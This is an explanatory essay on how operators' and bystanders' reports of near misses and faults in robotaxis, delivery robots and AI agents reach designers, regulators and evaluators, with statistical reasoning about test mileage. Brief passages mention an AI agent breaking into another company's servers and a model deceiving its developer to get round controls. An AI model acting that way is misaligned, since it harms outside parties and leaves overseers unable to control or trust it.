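# Learning from use: how operators' reports reach the designers, regulators and evaluators of new autonomous systems

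## Background: who reports, who needs to know, and what counts as a near miss

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that carry out a task with little or no moment-to-moment human control. The usual examples are driverless cars, crewless ships, delivery robots and AI agents (programs that pursue a goal by taking actions on computers and online). Surgical robots fit the term more loosely, since a surgeon still steers most of them. Designers test these systems before release, but some faults show up only in use, and the people who see them often had no part in building the system. Incident reporting is an organised way to get what those people saw to someone who can act on it. Airlines, railways and nuclear plants have done this for decades, but for AI the practice is new and unsettled.

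### What makes a system novel

A system is novel, for safety purposes, when it has no service record because nobody has run it for long enough, in enough places, to know how it tends to fail. A new diesel engine has no record either, but its engineers can use the records of earlier engines. This is much harder for systems whose behaviour depends on their surroundings. Delivery robots stall at broken pavements and unexpected construction work, according to Engadget's *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*, and no test track can include every kind of broken pavement. More generally, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that tests before release probe the failures testers anticipated, under controlled conditions, while real use adds attacks, unplanned uses and behaviour that nobody foresaw.

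The software also changes after release. An update can remove or introduce a fault in every robot in a fleet overnight, so a year of safe operation under the old version is only partial evidence about the new one. Performance can also decline gradually when the software hasn't changed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists this decline, known as model drift, among the ways AI systems come to cause harm.

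### Who sees the failure and who can fix it

The operator is the person or organisation that runs or supervises the system in daily use. The designer builds it and can change it. An affected outsider has neither role but is exposed to the system's behaviour. A regulator can set and enforce binding rules. A safety evaluator tests or investigates the system from outside the team that built it.

| | Cars | Ships | Surgery | AI agents |
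| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | Remote staff supervising a robotaxi fleet | Watchkeepers in a shore control centre | Surgeon and theatre team | A firm that lets an agent into its own systems |
| Affected outsider | An ambulance crew behind a stopped car | A fishing crew on a crossing course | The patient | A company whose servers an agent breaks into |
| Designer | Waymo | Kongsberg | Intuitive Surgical | Anthropic |
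| Regulator | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (US) | Norwegian Maritime Authority | Food and Drug Administration (US) | National authorities under the EU AI Act |
| Safety evaluator | National Transportation Safety Board (US) | Marine Accident Investigation Branch (UK) | Health Services Safety Investigations Body (England) | AI Security Institute (UK) |

One organisation can be both designer and operator. Waymo runs cars that it designs, and the delivery company DoorDash runs its own robot, Dot. In June 2026 a Dot drove into a police operation in Chandler, Arizona, despite officers' warnings. No operator was there, so the police had to contact DoorDash, which sent a technician to remove it. *Robot refuses to leave active SWAT scene in Arizona* (Geo News, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the robot had stopped and waited safely. Both accounts may well be true,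 since the robot did stop, but in the wrong place. Although the designer has the robot's log, it was people outside the company who knew what the stopped robot was obstructing.

People also act on what they see at different speeds. Gaube and colleagues describe layers of oversight with hospital examples: a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's AI-written report, a system designer watches for drift over many cases and eventually retrains the model, and a compliance officer uses patient reports to demand retraining. Only the radiologist acts in time to help that patient, but the designer is needed to prevent the same error from happening again, and may work in another organisation and never hear of the error.

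### From hazard to harm

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, divide the path to harm into four stages. A hazard is a set of conditions or capabilities in a system that enables it to cause harm. The hazard becomes a hazardous situation when someone puts the system in an environment where it could cause that harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, generally because of something beyond the system's control. A harm event is an event that caused harm. Testers can look for hazards and hazardous situations in advance, because these are standing conditions. Near misses and harm events, which Wei and Heim group together as incidents, become known only once the system is in use, and bystanders may be the first to notice them.

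Suppose a delivery robot stops whenever its software cannot classify what is around it. This does little damage on a pavement but is a hazard on a road crossing. The company then adds a route that crosses the street outside an ambulance station, which creates an exposed situation. An ambulance pulls out with its siren on, the robot stops halfway across, and the driver waits forty seconds before backing up and taking another street. The patient is fine, so this is a near miss. If the patient had been in cardiac arrest, the same robot behaviour and the same delay might have led to a harm event.

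Real cases are harder to classify. In January 2026 an ambulance carrying a patient collided with a delivery robot in Hollywood. CBS News' *Ambulance collides with food delivery robot in Hollywood, no injuries reported* (2026) says that a second ambulance had to complete the journey, and that delay may itself have been a harm. In Austin a Waymo car blocked an ambulance heading to a shooting. In CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*, the county's emergency medical chief said that crews were on scene within 57 seconds and that he did not believe the incident had affected patients. This was a medical judgement that could not have been made from the car's logs.

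Near misses are worth collecting partly because there are so many of them. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Near misses can also show which safeguards held, which Johnson (2003), in *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, lists first among the arguments for collecting them. But the case for learning from them assumes that they have the same causes as accidents, and the evidence for that is mixed. Johnson cites supporting data from the Dutch chemical industry and then a challenge from Wright, who drew on 165 confidential reports from Scottish railways. Technical faults made up 20.7% of the causes of near misses but only 1.3% of the causes of "unsafe acts", such as a driver departing from procedure. Management and organisational causes made up 29.7% for near misses and 54.3% for unsafe acts. Wright compared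 two kinds of minor event, not near misses with accidents, so her result doesn't refute the assumption, but it suggests that someone who studies only near misses may fix technical faults and overlook management problems.

None of this vocabulary is standard. Wei and Heim found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and a year later Sidhu and colleagues still found definitions split over whether an event without harm counts. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes "near harm". The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose wording many others borrow, requires actual harm for an incident. It uses "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains. The robot's forty seconds would therefore be an incident in the database and a hazard at the OECD. Wei and Heim would call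 the same event a near miss and the stopping rule the hazard. The EU AI Act obliges companies to report "serious incidents", which exclude near misses. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, also mostly requires harm, but it covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Older fields have been quicker to use near misses, and *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that even international banking rules treat near-miss data as an input to risk management.

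Some writers instead define incidents by cause, as failures or errors. That definition would not fit the invented robot well, because its software did exactly what its designers wrote.

It can also be unclear how many incidents to count. If one rule makes ten robots stop on ten crossings, that could be one incident or ten, and Sidhu and colleagues list the question as open. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adopts a workable convention, in which one harmful event or one continuous episode is one incident, and later lawsuits and recalls are part of it. When it is unclear whether two records describe the same incident, its procedure keeps them separate, because a duplicate record is better than losing an incident through a wrong merge.

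Security reports need different information from safety reports. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) explains that in conventional security reporting an attacker exploits a weakness and the operator is the victim, whereas safety is about protecting outsiders from the system. If an attacker hijacks an AI agent and uses it against a third party, the incident fits both descriptions.

### Kinds of reporting

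A mandatory system requires reports by law and may penalize failure to report. A voluntary system has no formal penalties, so it depends on goodwill or on some benefit to the reporter. Mandates generally cover severe harm, while near misses are mostly left to voluntary schemes. Wei and Heim (2026, published version) counted four jurisdictions with mandates specific to general-purpose AI as of November 2025: China, the EU, California and South Korea. New York has since adopted California's definition of a reportable event.

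The exact wording of a reporting mandate matters because companies report only what it requires. Wei and Heim describe US state laws that exempted encrypted data from breach notification, so companies did not report thefts even when the encryption key was also stolen. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that ended the exemption for those cases.

A reporting scheme can aim to help people learn from failures or to hold someone responsible for them. It is difficult to do both, because an engineer who expects a fine will hesitate to describe the mistake. Schemes therefore differ in who knows the reporter's name. In an open system, everyone who sees the report knows it, and in an anonymous system, only the reporter does. In a confidential system, a few trusted people know the name and remove it before passing the report on, as in US aviation's best-known scheme. Johnson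 describes how investigators at CIRAS, a confidential British rail scheme, interviewed reporters without calling their workplace, then returned the original form and kept no copy. They typed up an account, removed the identifying details and stored it on a computer with no network connection. Managers received anonymised reports every three months.

Anonymous reporting protects the reporter more than confidential reporting does, but nobody can ask the reporter follow-up questions, and false reports are harder to weed out. With autonomous systems, an engineer also needs the time and place of the event to find the right log, which might identify the reporter. This is a reason to prefer confidential reporting, provided that the trusted go-between can fetch the log before removing those details.

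### Six steps from observation to change

Feedback works when people notice an event, report it, interpret the report, and change the design, the rules or the tests. These changes can come in any order, and a report may need only one of them.

In the invented case, a paramedic notices the problem but the company's remote supervisor does not, because supervisors of delivery robots step in only when necessary and the log shows a correct stop. Automated monitoring often has gaps like this. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A problem that someone notices may still go unreported. The bystander in Futurism's *Two Delivery Bots Blunder Into the Middle of a Police Incident* filmed two robots that had stopped beside police and paramedics in Hollywood, but a video online may not reach an engineer.

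The paramedic next has to work out whom to tell. Consumers with a faulty product mostly tell the retailer or service provider. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% had done so, while 26% had told the manufacturer and 10% a government agency. The paramedic didn't buy the robot, so she has no retailer to tell. She tells her dispatcher, who logs a delay, and a manager emails the address on the robot's side. Luckily, she wrote down the time and the street corner.

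Someone at the company now has to interpret the email. An engineer first guesses that a wheel jammed, but learns from the log that the flashing lights confused the robot's classifier, which triggered the stopping rule. The ambulance service searches its delay records and finds two similar stops at other crossings. Three stops with the same cause suggest a problem with the rule rather than bad luck.

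Readers of operators' reports want different things from the same facts, and Sidhu and colleagues trace much of the disagreement over report forms to this. The European Commission's draft form collects serial numbers and software versions, which identify the product, while the OECD's collects more about how and where people were using the system.

The designer needs a reproducible case to change the design, with conditions described precisely enough to make the fault happen again on demand. Without one, an engineer cannot tell whether a fix worked or the fault has simply not recurred. In this example, the case consists of the sensor recording, the software version and the position on the crossing. The engineers replay the recording, write a new rule (when on a roadway, move to the nearer kerb and alert a supervisor), replay the recording with the new rule and send the update to the fleet.

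A regulator deciding whether to change the rules needs a rate it can compare between companies, as well as the evidence and legal power to act. Suppose this company has had three blocked ambulances in 20,000 hours of operation and a rival has had one in 2,000. The rival has fewer reports but more than three times the rate, although a single event is weak evidence for any rate. The regulator may also lack the legal power to act. Over 20 US states class delivery robots as pedestrians, according to Engadget, so the rules on vehicles may not apply to them. In the invented city, the council instead uses its permits to require companies to report every blocked emergency vehicle, together with their hours of operation.

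The safety evaluator needs a test scenario that is general enough to run on any company's robot and specific enough to pass or fail. For example, a robot is halfway over a two-lane crossing when an ambulance with its siren on approaches from behind a parked van, and the robot must clear the lane within ten seconds. The evaluator then varies the light, the traffic and the direction of approach. The evaluator should also use some runs to check for problems that the fix itself might cause, such as the robot now heading for the kerb straight across the ambulance's path.

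Somebody should also write back to the paramedic. Johnson lists feedback as one of the main reasons for having a reporting scheme, because it shows people that someone took their concern seriously and acted on it. If she hears nothing, she may not send an email next time.

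## Why testing before release cannot replace experience in use

A new delivery robot that makes 1,000 crossings without a failure may be very reliable, or it may fail on average once in every 500 crossings and have been lucky. The clean record is some evidence of reliability, but less than the company testing the robot might think. A short calculation shows how much such a record proves and why the designers of very safe systems can't finish learning about them before release.

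### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the robot fails on any one crossing, and suppose that what happens on one crossing has no bearing on the next. The chance of n crossings in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p would make a long clean run unlikely, so an analyst can rule out every p that gave the run less than a 5% chance of happening. The highest value left standing is the solution of

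(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials without failure. For the robot, the bound is about 3 in 1,000. The true rate may be lower, but a fleet of 50 such robots, each making 100 crossings a day, could fail 15 times a day on average without contradicting the test.

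In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a company would need them to drive 3 divided by 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

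Even 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Under the same formula, one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. A company that wants to know its fatality rate to within 20%, rather than just show that the rate is below a limit, has to wait for about 96 deaths. At the human rate that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the hundred cars. The safer the cars are, the longer this takes, because there are fewer deaths to count. Injuries are more common, at about 77 reported per 100 million miles for human drivers, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is below the human rate.

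### What the driverless mileage can settle

Real fleets have now driven that far. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas to the end of June 2026. Waymo (2026) put its pace that month at more than 4 million miles a week. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) gives two million, but the total grew by about 50 million miles between March and June, which fits the higher figure. If that pace held, the projected total for early October is around 325 million miles.

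| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Death alone | Not published | Not compared | Too few miles |

For every outcome except deaths counted alone, the gap between Waymo and human drivers is far too large to be luck. Waymo had about three crashes involving serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected from its benchmark for human drivers. Single cities are harder to judge. In Los Angeles, Waymo had no such crashes in 67 million miles, which by the rule of three puts its rate below 0.045 per million miles, well under the local human rate of 0.15. Atlanta had none either, but in only 8.6 million miles. That puts Waymo's rate there below 0.35, but the human rate is 0.22,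 so the Atlanta record doesn't yet show that Waymo has fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

It is still unclear whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, and Waymo says it has too few miles to test deaths separately. Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, puts the number of fatal collisions involving Waymo cars at three by late August, with Waymo apparently at fault in none. In the Dallas case that CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) covers, police said that another car struck the man first. Such cases should still be counted, because the human rate also includes blameless drivers. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect about 3.3 deaths over the distance Waymo had probably covered by then. Three fatal collisions are compatible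 with any true rate from roughly 0.3 to 2.5 per 100 million miles, so the cars could be several times safer than people in this respect or twice as dangerous. This comparison is rough, because the collisions come from all of Waymo's cities and the mileage from five of them, and the human rate covers every kind of road. The large fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths too, but it is indirect evidence.

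*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), provides some independent support. The researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below that of human drivers. It was 76% lower in Phoenix and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The sample contained no fatal crash.

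Critics cited by Infobae object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo responds with a study, made with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than recent-model cars with human drivers. That answers much of the objection. Infobae also reports a different objection from Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, who argues that aggregate figures can understate edge cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. Driving more miles won't resolve this objection, because a car that blocks an ambulance without touching it adds nothing to the crash rate.

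### What near misses add

When accidents are too rare to count, near misses can be counted instead. A fleet that runs 1,000 hours a day, with one accident per million hours and 300 near misses per accident, would average one accident every 1,000 days and one near miss every 3.3 days. In its first year it has about a 70% chance of no accident, but it should have around 110 near misses. Kalra and Paddock's figure for estimating a rate to within 20% is 96 events. The fleet would take about 320 days to record that many near misses and about 263 years to record that many accidents.

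Near misses also show a change in risk sooner than accidents do. Suppose an update doubles the rates of both. The fleet, which normally has near misses nine times a month, now has 18 in a month, a count that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time. Accidents now happen every 500 days instead of every 1,000, so it would take years to notice the change from accidents alone.

All this assumes that someone reports every near miss, which rarely happens, and that the ratio stays constant. The figure of 300 comes from *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) by Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer. He wrote that for each accident with a major injury, there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Generations of safety managers took this to mean that cutting small events would cut large ones in proportion. But the safety consultant Fred Manuele, reviewing Heinrich's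 work in 2011, found no surviving records to support the ratio and noted that its wording changed between editions.

There is also reason to doubt that any such ratio carries over from one system to another. In Waymo's figures, human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for each one with a serious injury or death, while Waymo has about 60. Waymo's ratio is based on only three serious crashes, so it could be far off. Still, applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious crashes instead of three. For a system that rarely fails but fails badly, the same method could give an estimate that is too low.

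The deeper criticism, which arose from Wright's railway data, is that minor and major events may have different causes. Suppose a robot fleet has 3,000 near misses and ten accidents. Stalling at kerbs causes 2,900 of the near misses and one of the accidents, while misjudging fast vehicles causes the other 100 near misses and nine accidents. Fixing the stalls would cut near misses by 97% but accidents by only 10%, so a company that judged safety by near misses would greatly overestimate the improvement. Something like this happened at BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. An independent panel led by James Baker later found that BP had taken its improving personal injury rate as a sign that its industrial processes were safe.

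Near misses are still useful, but an analyst should sort them by cause and potential severity before counting them. The company already had records of the 100 near misses with fast vehicles, which deserved far more attention than the 2,900 stalls.

### What an update does to the record

The argument so far treats the miles as repeated trials of the same thing. In a mailing-list discussion quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher, pointed out that the RAND argument assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. With a driverless car, both soon change.

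On the strictest view, an update resets the mileage count to zero. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, comes close to this when it warns against presuming that evidence for one configuration is valid after a material change. Waymo would then need to freeze its software for about 16 months to collect the 275 million miles needed to assess deaths on a single version. For crashes with a serious injury or death, it would need only three or four weeks, since about 14 million miles without such a crash would be enough to beat the human benchmark. A large fleet can therefore re-check the more common harms soon after each update, but it can re-check deaths only if it stops updating.

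After most updates, some of the old version's record still applies, because the new version usually shares most of its code. A change to the map display, for example, shouldn't erase what a company knows about the brakes. How much of the record carries over is an engineering judgement about what changed. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases. It argues that splitting them would leave too few events to analyse, that studies of emergency braking also pool different manufacturers' systems, and that recent miles make up most of the total. It relies on a separate review before each release to show that the new version is safe.

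Pooling crash data across software versions is a fair way to measure the service's overall effect on road safety, but a poor way to detect that the latest version is worse. If an update doubled Waymo's rate of injury crashes and ran for four weeks, the pooled rate would rise from 0.67 to about 0.71 per million miles, a change few readers would notice. In those four weeks, the cars would have had about 21 injury crashes, compared with about 11 under the old version.

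The people using a system also change. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that repeated smooth use can make people rely on an AI system faster than its reliability justifies, while severe failures are too rare to correct them. Their examples are mostly office software and AI agents, and they offer the idea as a framework rather than a measurement. But it suggests that a long run without failures in any supervised system may lead the supervisor to watch less closely, even though it is also evidence that the system works. AI agents that store memories can also change without an update, because past conversations can alter what they do later.

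### Failure rates too low to test

Passenger aircraft have to meet a far stricter safety standard than cars. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual threshold as one failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying continuously. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, made this argument about flight software in the early 1990s. They added that running several moderately reliable programs side by side does not avoid the problem. Their small chances of failure can be multiplied together only if the programs fail independently, and demonstrating independence at such low rates is as hard as testing the whole system. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already shown in 1986 that programs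 written separately by students to the same specification failed together more often than independence allows.

Bev Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by a different argument. If an observer initially treats all values of the failure rate λ as equally likely, then after t hours without a failure the observer's probability density for λ is t e^(−λt). The chance of surviving another t hours at a given λ is e^(−λt), and averaging this over the density gives exactly one half. So a system that has run for ten years without failure has only even odds of running for another ten, which is far from enough to show a failure rate of one in a billion per hour. An observer who starts with good reasons for confidence, such as careful development or a mathematical proof, can claim more, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could make such reasons strong enough to support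 that rate.

Airliners are extremely safe. John Downer, a sociologist, argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that this is because manufacturers change their designs slowly, not because of tests and certification. In his account, the lessons of decades of flying and of many investigated crashes therefore still apply to the next model. The Boeing 737 MAX illustrates the risk of departing from this practice. Boeing added new flight-control software to a type that airlines had flown since 1968, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

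If Downer is right, the makers of driverless cars and AI agents can't expect aviation's reliability while updating their systems every few weeks. One reply is that they don't need that much reliability. Human drivers cause about one death per 3.7 million hours of driving, assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour, and matching that rate is several hundred times less demanding than achieving one failure per billion hours. Large fleets also collect experience quickly. Both points are sound, and they suggest reading Downer's argument as a limit on how fast designers can safely change a system. They can change it about as fast as new experience replaces the old, which depends on how rare the harm is.

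### Learning by using, and the cost of learning late

Economists recognized the value of experience in use well before driverless cars. Nathan Rosenberg, in *Inside the Black Box* (1982), distinguished learning by doing, in which a manufacturer gets better at making a product, from learning by using, in which people find out what the product is like after long service. His main example was aircraft. Some of what airlines learned went back into the design, and the rest improved their own practice, for example by showing how long an engine could safely run between overhauls. Similarly, a paramedic's email might lead the company to change the robot's stopping rule, or it might only teach ambulance drivers to avoid one crossing. What the drivers learn then reaches the designer only if someone reports it.

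Learning this way has a drawback, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, society could easily change it but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it has become slow and expensive. Collingridge advised people to choose technologies they could correct cheaply after finding a mistake. He didn't think better forecasting would solve the dilemma.

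A company can change the stopping rule in every robot in a fleet overnight, but a software update can't undo the lock-in that Collingridge feared, which builds up around the software. An update can't restore the bus routes that a city cut because robotaxis were cheaper, or give a hospital back the staff who could do the work without the AI system.

### Can simulation fill the gap?

A company could instead simulate the billions of miles. Nobody gets hurt in a simulation, and engineers can include rare events as often as they like. They can also test each update on earlier scenes before releasing it, which deals with much of the problem of changing software. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the drivers with its software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the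 other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths that road mileage can't yet supply.

A system's true failure rate, as He and colleagues explain, is an average over the situations it will meet, weighted by how often each occurs. A simulator instead averages over its designers' model of those situations, using a model of the system in place of the real one. Where these models are wrong, more simulated miles give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate, and He and colleagues warn that this estimate may understate the risk. The rule of three still holds, but it bounds only the failure rate in the simulator.

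In the invented ambulance case, the robot stopped because flashing lights confused its classifier. If the engineers had simulated ambulances with plain paint and steady headlights, the robot could have crossed a billion simulated roads without failing. They didn't know to include flashing lights until they heard from the paramedic. The Chandler reconstructions have the same limit because they contain only crashes that human drivers had. A driverless car may avoid all of those crashes but have others that a human driver would not.

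He and colleagues propose a middle way, in which engineers prove statistically that the remaining risk is below a set threshold and then lower the threshold step by step. This would clearly improve on counting simulated miles. But the proof would still depend on a description of the real environment, much of which has to come from use.

### When is it acceptable to learn on the public?

If some knowledge comes only from use, then a release is partly an experiment, and most of its subjects did not volunteer. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), by the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, adapts the principles of medical research ethics into 16 conditions for such experiments. Several concern harm and learning. There should be no other reasonable way to get the knowledge, and those in charge should monitor the experiment, contain its risks, scale it up gradually, and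 be able and willing to stop it. Others concern consent and fairness. People should know about the experiment and be able to influence it and withdraw from it, and a democratically legitimate body should approve it. Vulnerable people should get extra protection, and those who bear the hazards should get a fair share of the benefits.

Robotaxis do fairly well on the conditions about learning. Waymo expanded gradually, opening its public service in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and it publishes its mileage, which IIHS says other companies do not do. Whether the same knowledge could have been gained by other means has to be judged separately for each fault. A test track could not have shown a fleet's fatality rate. But a company could have tested how its robotaxi responds to a siren by asking an ambulance service to drive past it, so it would be hard to defend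 exposing the public to risk to learn that.

Consent is the weak point of learning from use, because pedestrians and patients in blocked ambulances, unlike passengers, did not choose the car. They can withdraw only by staying off the street. Approval by an elected body can partly stand in for individual consent, but some of that approval is contested. Infobae reports that several of the largest US cities remain reluctant to allow Waymo, citing traffic disruption and lost jobs.

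The main counterargument is that delaying release also leads to deaths. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) argues that cars released early might improve sooner and save more lives overall, but adds that a backlash after a crash could stop the industry. Teoh and colleagues name two crashes that shut down programmes. In one, in 2018, an Uber car killed a pedestrian. In the other, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

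Waymo's record now makes the argument from lives saved strong. The argument was much weaker when the first cars went out, because it assumed the safety that the experiment was supposed to measure. It is just as weak today for a new company whose cars have driven no miles. For such a company, van de Poel's conditions about containment and stopping matter most, because they limit the damage if the assumption is wrong, though they depend on someone noticing the error.

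## What operators notice, and how it is recorded

A fault in service can come to light when an operator reports it, software detects it in the system's data, or an outsider complains. These routes overlap less than one might expect. In the invented ambulance case, for example, only the paramedic noticed the problem.

Operators are good at noticing behaviour that is odd but breaks no rule. A supervisor can report that a robot has started to hesitate at a kerb it used to cross, even if no engineer defined hesitation as a fault. But operators miss events that happen too fast or while they are looking at another screen, and they often don't write down what they do see. Liu, Ningzhe and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a Near-Miss Reporting System for Roadside Responders*, surveyed more than 1,300 tow-truck drivers, police officers, firefighters and others at risk from passing traffic at work.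 About 85% thought that reporting near misses could improve safety, yet over 40% of those in towing had never been trained to report an incident. Most responders had no computer at hand, so a form that worked on a phone would probably bring in more reports.

Automatic triggers work when nobody is watching, and they apply the same standard over time. They can find only events that the sensors detect and an engineer has defined in advance, a limit they share with simulation.

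Outsiders see consequences that the company's sensors miss. A school district, for example, saw driverless cars pass its stopped buses, and firefighters saw the cars get in their way. Outsiders' complaints usually lack technical detail, because a bystander can't tell which software version a car is running or even whether the software is driving. Outsiders are also more likely to complain about visible annoyances than about dangers that are hard to notice, and many have nowhere to send a complaint.

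California opened one such channel in July 2026. A police officer who sees a driverless car apparently break a traffic law can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The officer records the time, place, number plate and alleged violation, and confirms that the automation was engaged. The *Order to Adopt* from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which contains the state's new rules, requires the company to pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or 24 hours if the officer marked it urgent. But only police officers can issue these notices, and only for traffic violations, so a paramedic stuck behind a lawfully stopped car still has no form for reporting the problem.

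### An automatic trigger, worked through

A common trigger for vehicles is time to collision, which is the gap between two objects divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car that is 12 metres from a stopped van and approaching at 8 metres per second has

12 m ÷ 8 m/s = 1.5 s

before it hits the van, if neither changes speed. The software can calculate this many times a second and save a recording whenever the figure drops below a threshold.

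Setting the threshold is harder. Suppose a fleet has 10,000 close approaches in a month, and engineers who watched all of them would call 100 dangerous. The results might look like this:

| Threshold | Recordings saved | Dangerous events caught | Dangerous events missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 s | 90 | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| 1.5 s | 400 | 85 | 15 | 315 |
| 3.0 s | 4,000 | 99 | 1 | 3,901 |

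Raising the threshold from 1.0 to 1.5 seconds catches 25 more dangerous events, with about 11 extra false alarms for each. Raising it again to 3.0 seconds catches another 14, with about 256 extra false alarms for each. If an engineer needs five minutes per recording, this second increase raises the monthly work from 33 hours to 333. A company might reasonably stop at 1.5 seconds, but it should also review a random sample of the approaches that didn't set off the trigger. Without that sample, it would never learn of the 15 dangerous events it missed, while its engineers would complain about the 315 false alarms every month, and the threshold would tend to get stricter over time.

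Time to collision is also an incomplete measure of danger. At 8 metres per second and a time to collision of 1.5 seconds, the car behind the van has room to spare, because braking at 5 metres per second squared stops it in 6.4 metres. At 20 metres per second and a gap of 30 metres, the time to collision is still 1.5 seconds, but the car needs 40 metres to stop. A car that follows another one metre behind at the same speed never sets off the trigger, because it has no closing speed. A car whose software fails to detect a cyclist doesn't set it off either, because the software has no gap to measure.

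California's new rules require companies to report hard braking by cars on testing permits. A report is due each time the automated system brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. The report includes the distance and closing speed of whatever set off the braking, so the DMV can work out the time to collision. It also includes the type of object, and one option is "no recognized object", which may help to find cars that brake for nothing.

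The DMV narrowed this trigger after its first proposal. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says that a looser threshold would have included harmless manoeuvres, which the public might have misread as signs of danger. That is a fair concern, but under the narrower trigger, hard braking goes unreported on 25-mile-per-hour streets, where people are more likely to be on foot. The DMV also dropped a requirement to explain the causes of each event, because companies would have had to review the events by hand. As a result, the DMV can see where cars brake hard but has to ask the company for the cause.

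### Why California stopped counting takeovers

For about a decade, California's best-known safety figure for driverless cars was the number of disengagements, which are events where a test driver takes over or the software hands back control. Journalists ranked companies by their test miles per disengagement.

How often drivers take over depends on the drivers as well as the software. Suppose two companies each drive 10,000 test miles with equally good software, and each would have three collisions if nobody stepped in. The first tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt. They do so 100 times and prevent all three collisions. The second tells its drivers to wait until they are sure they need to. They take over ten times, once too late. The second company looks ten times better by miles per disengagement, although it had the only crash. A company that cared about its ranking therefore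 had a reason to make its drivers less careful, or to test on easier roads.

It wasn't clear what companies should count as a disengagement. In the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* limited the term to detected failures and takeovers required for safe operation, which left companies to judge which takeovers were required. The DMV has since described the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. Since the DMV's description differs from the rule's text, companies probably didn't all count the same thing.

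The DMV has now abolished the count, saying that it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies had pressed for this change and proposed the measure that replaced the count for cars with test drivers. A company must now report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction that stopped the system from driving reliably. Cautious takeovers therefore no longer count against a company, but much still depends on the company's judgement. If a driver takes over because the car is about to pull out in front of a cyclist, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. Companies must, however, report these malfunctions even if a simulation predicts that no crash would have followed.

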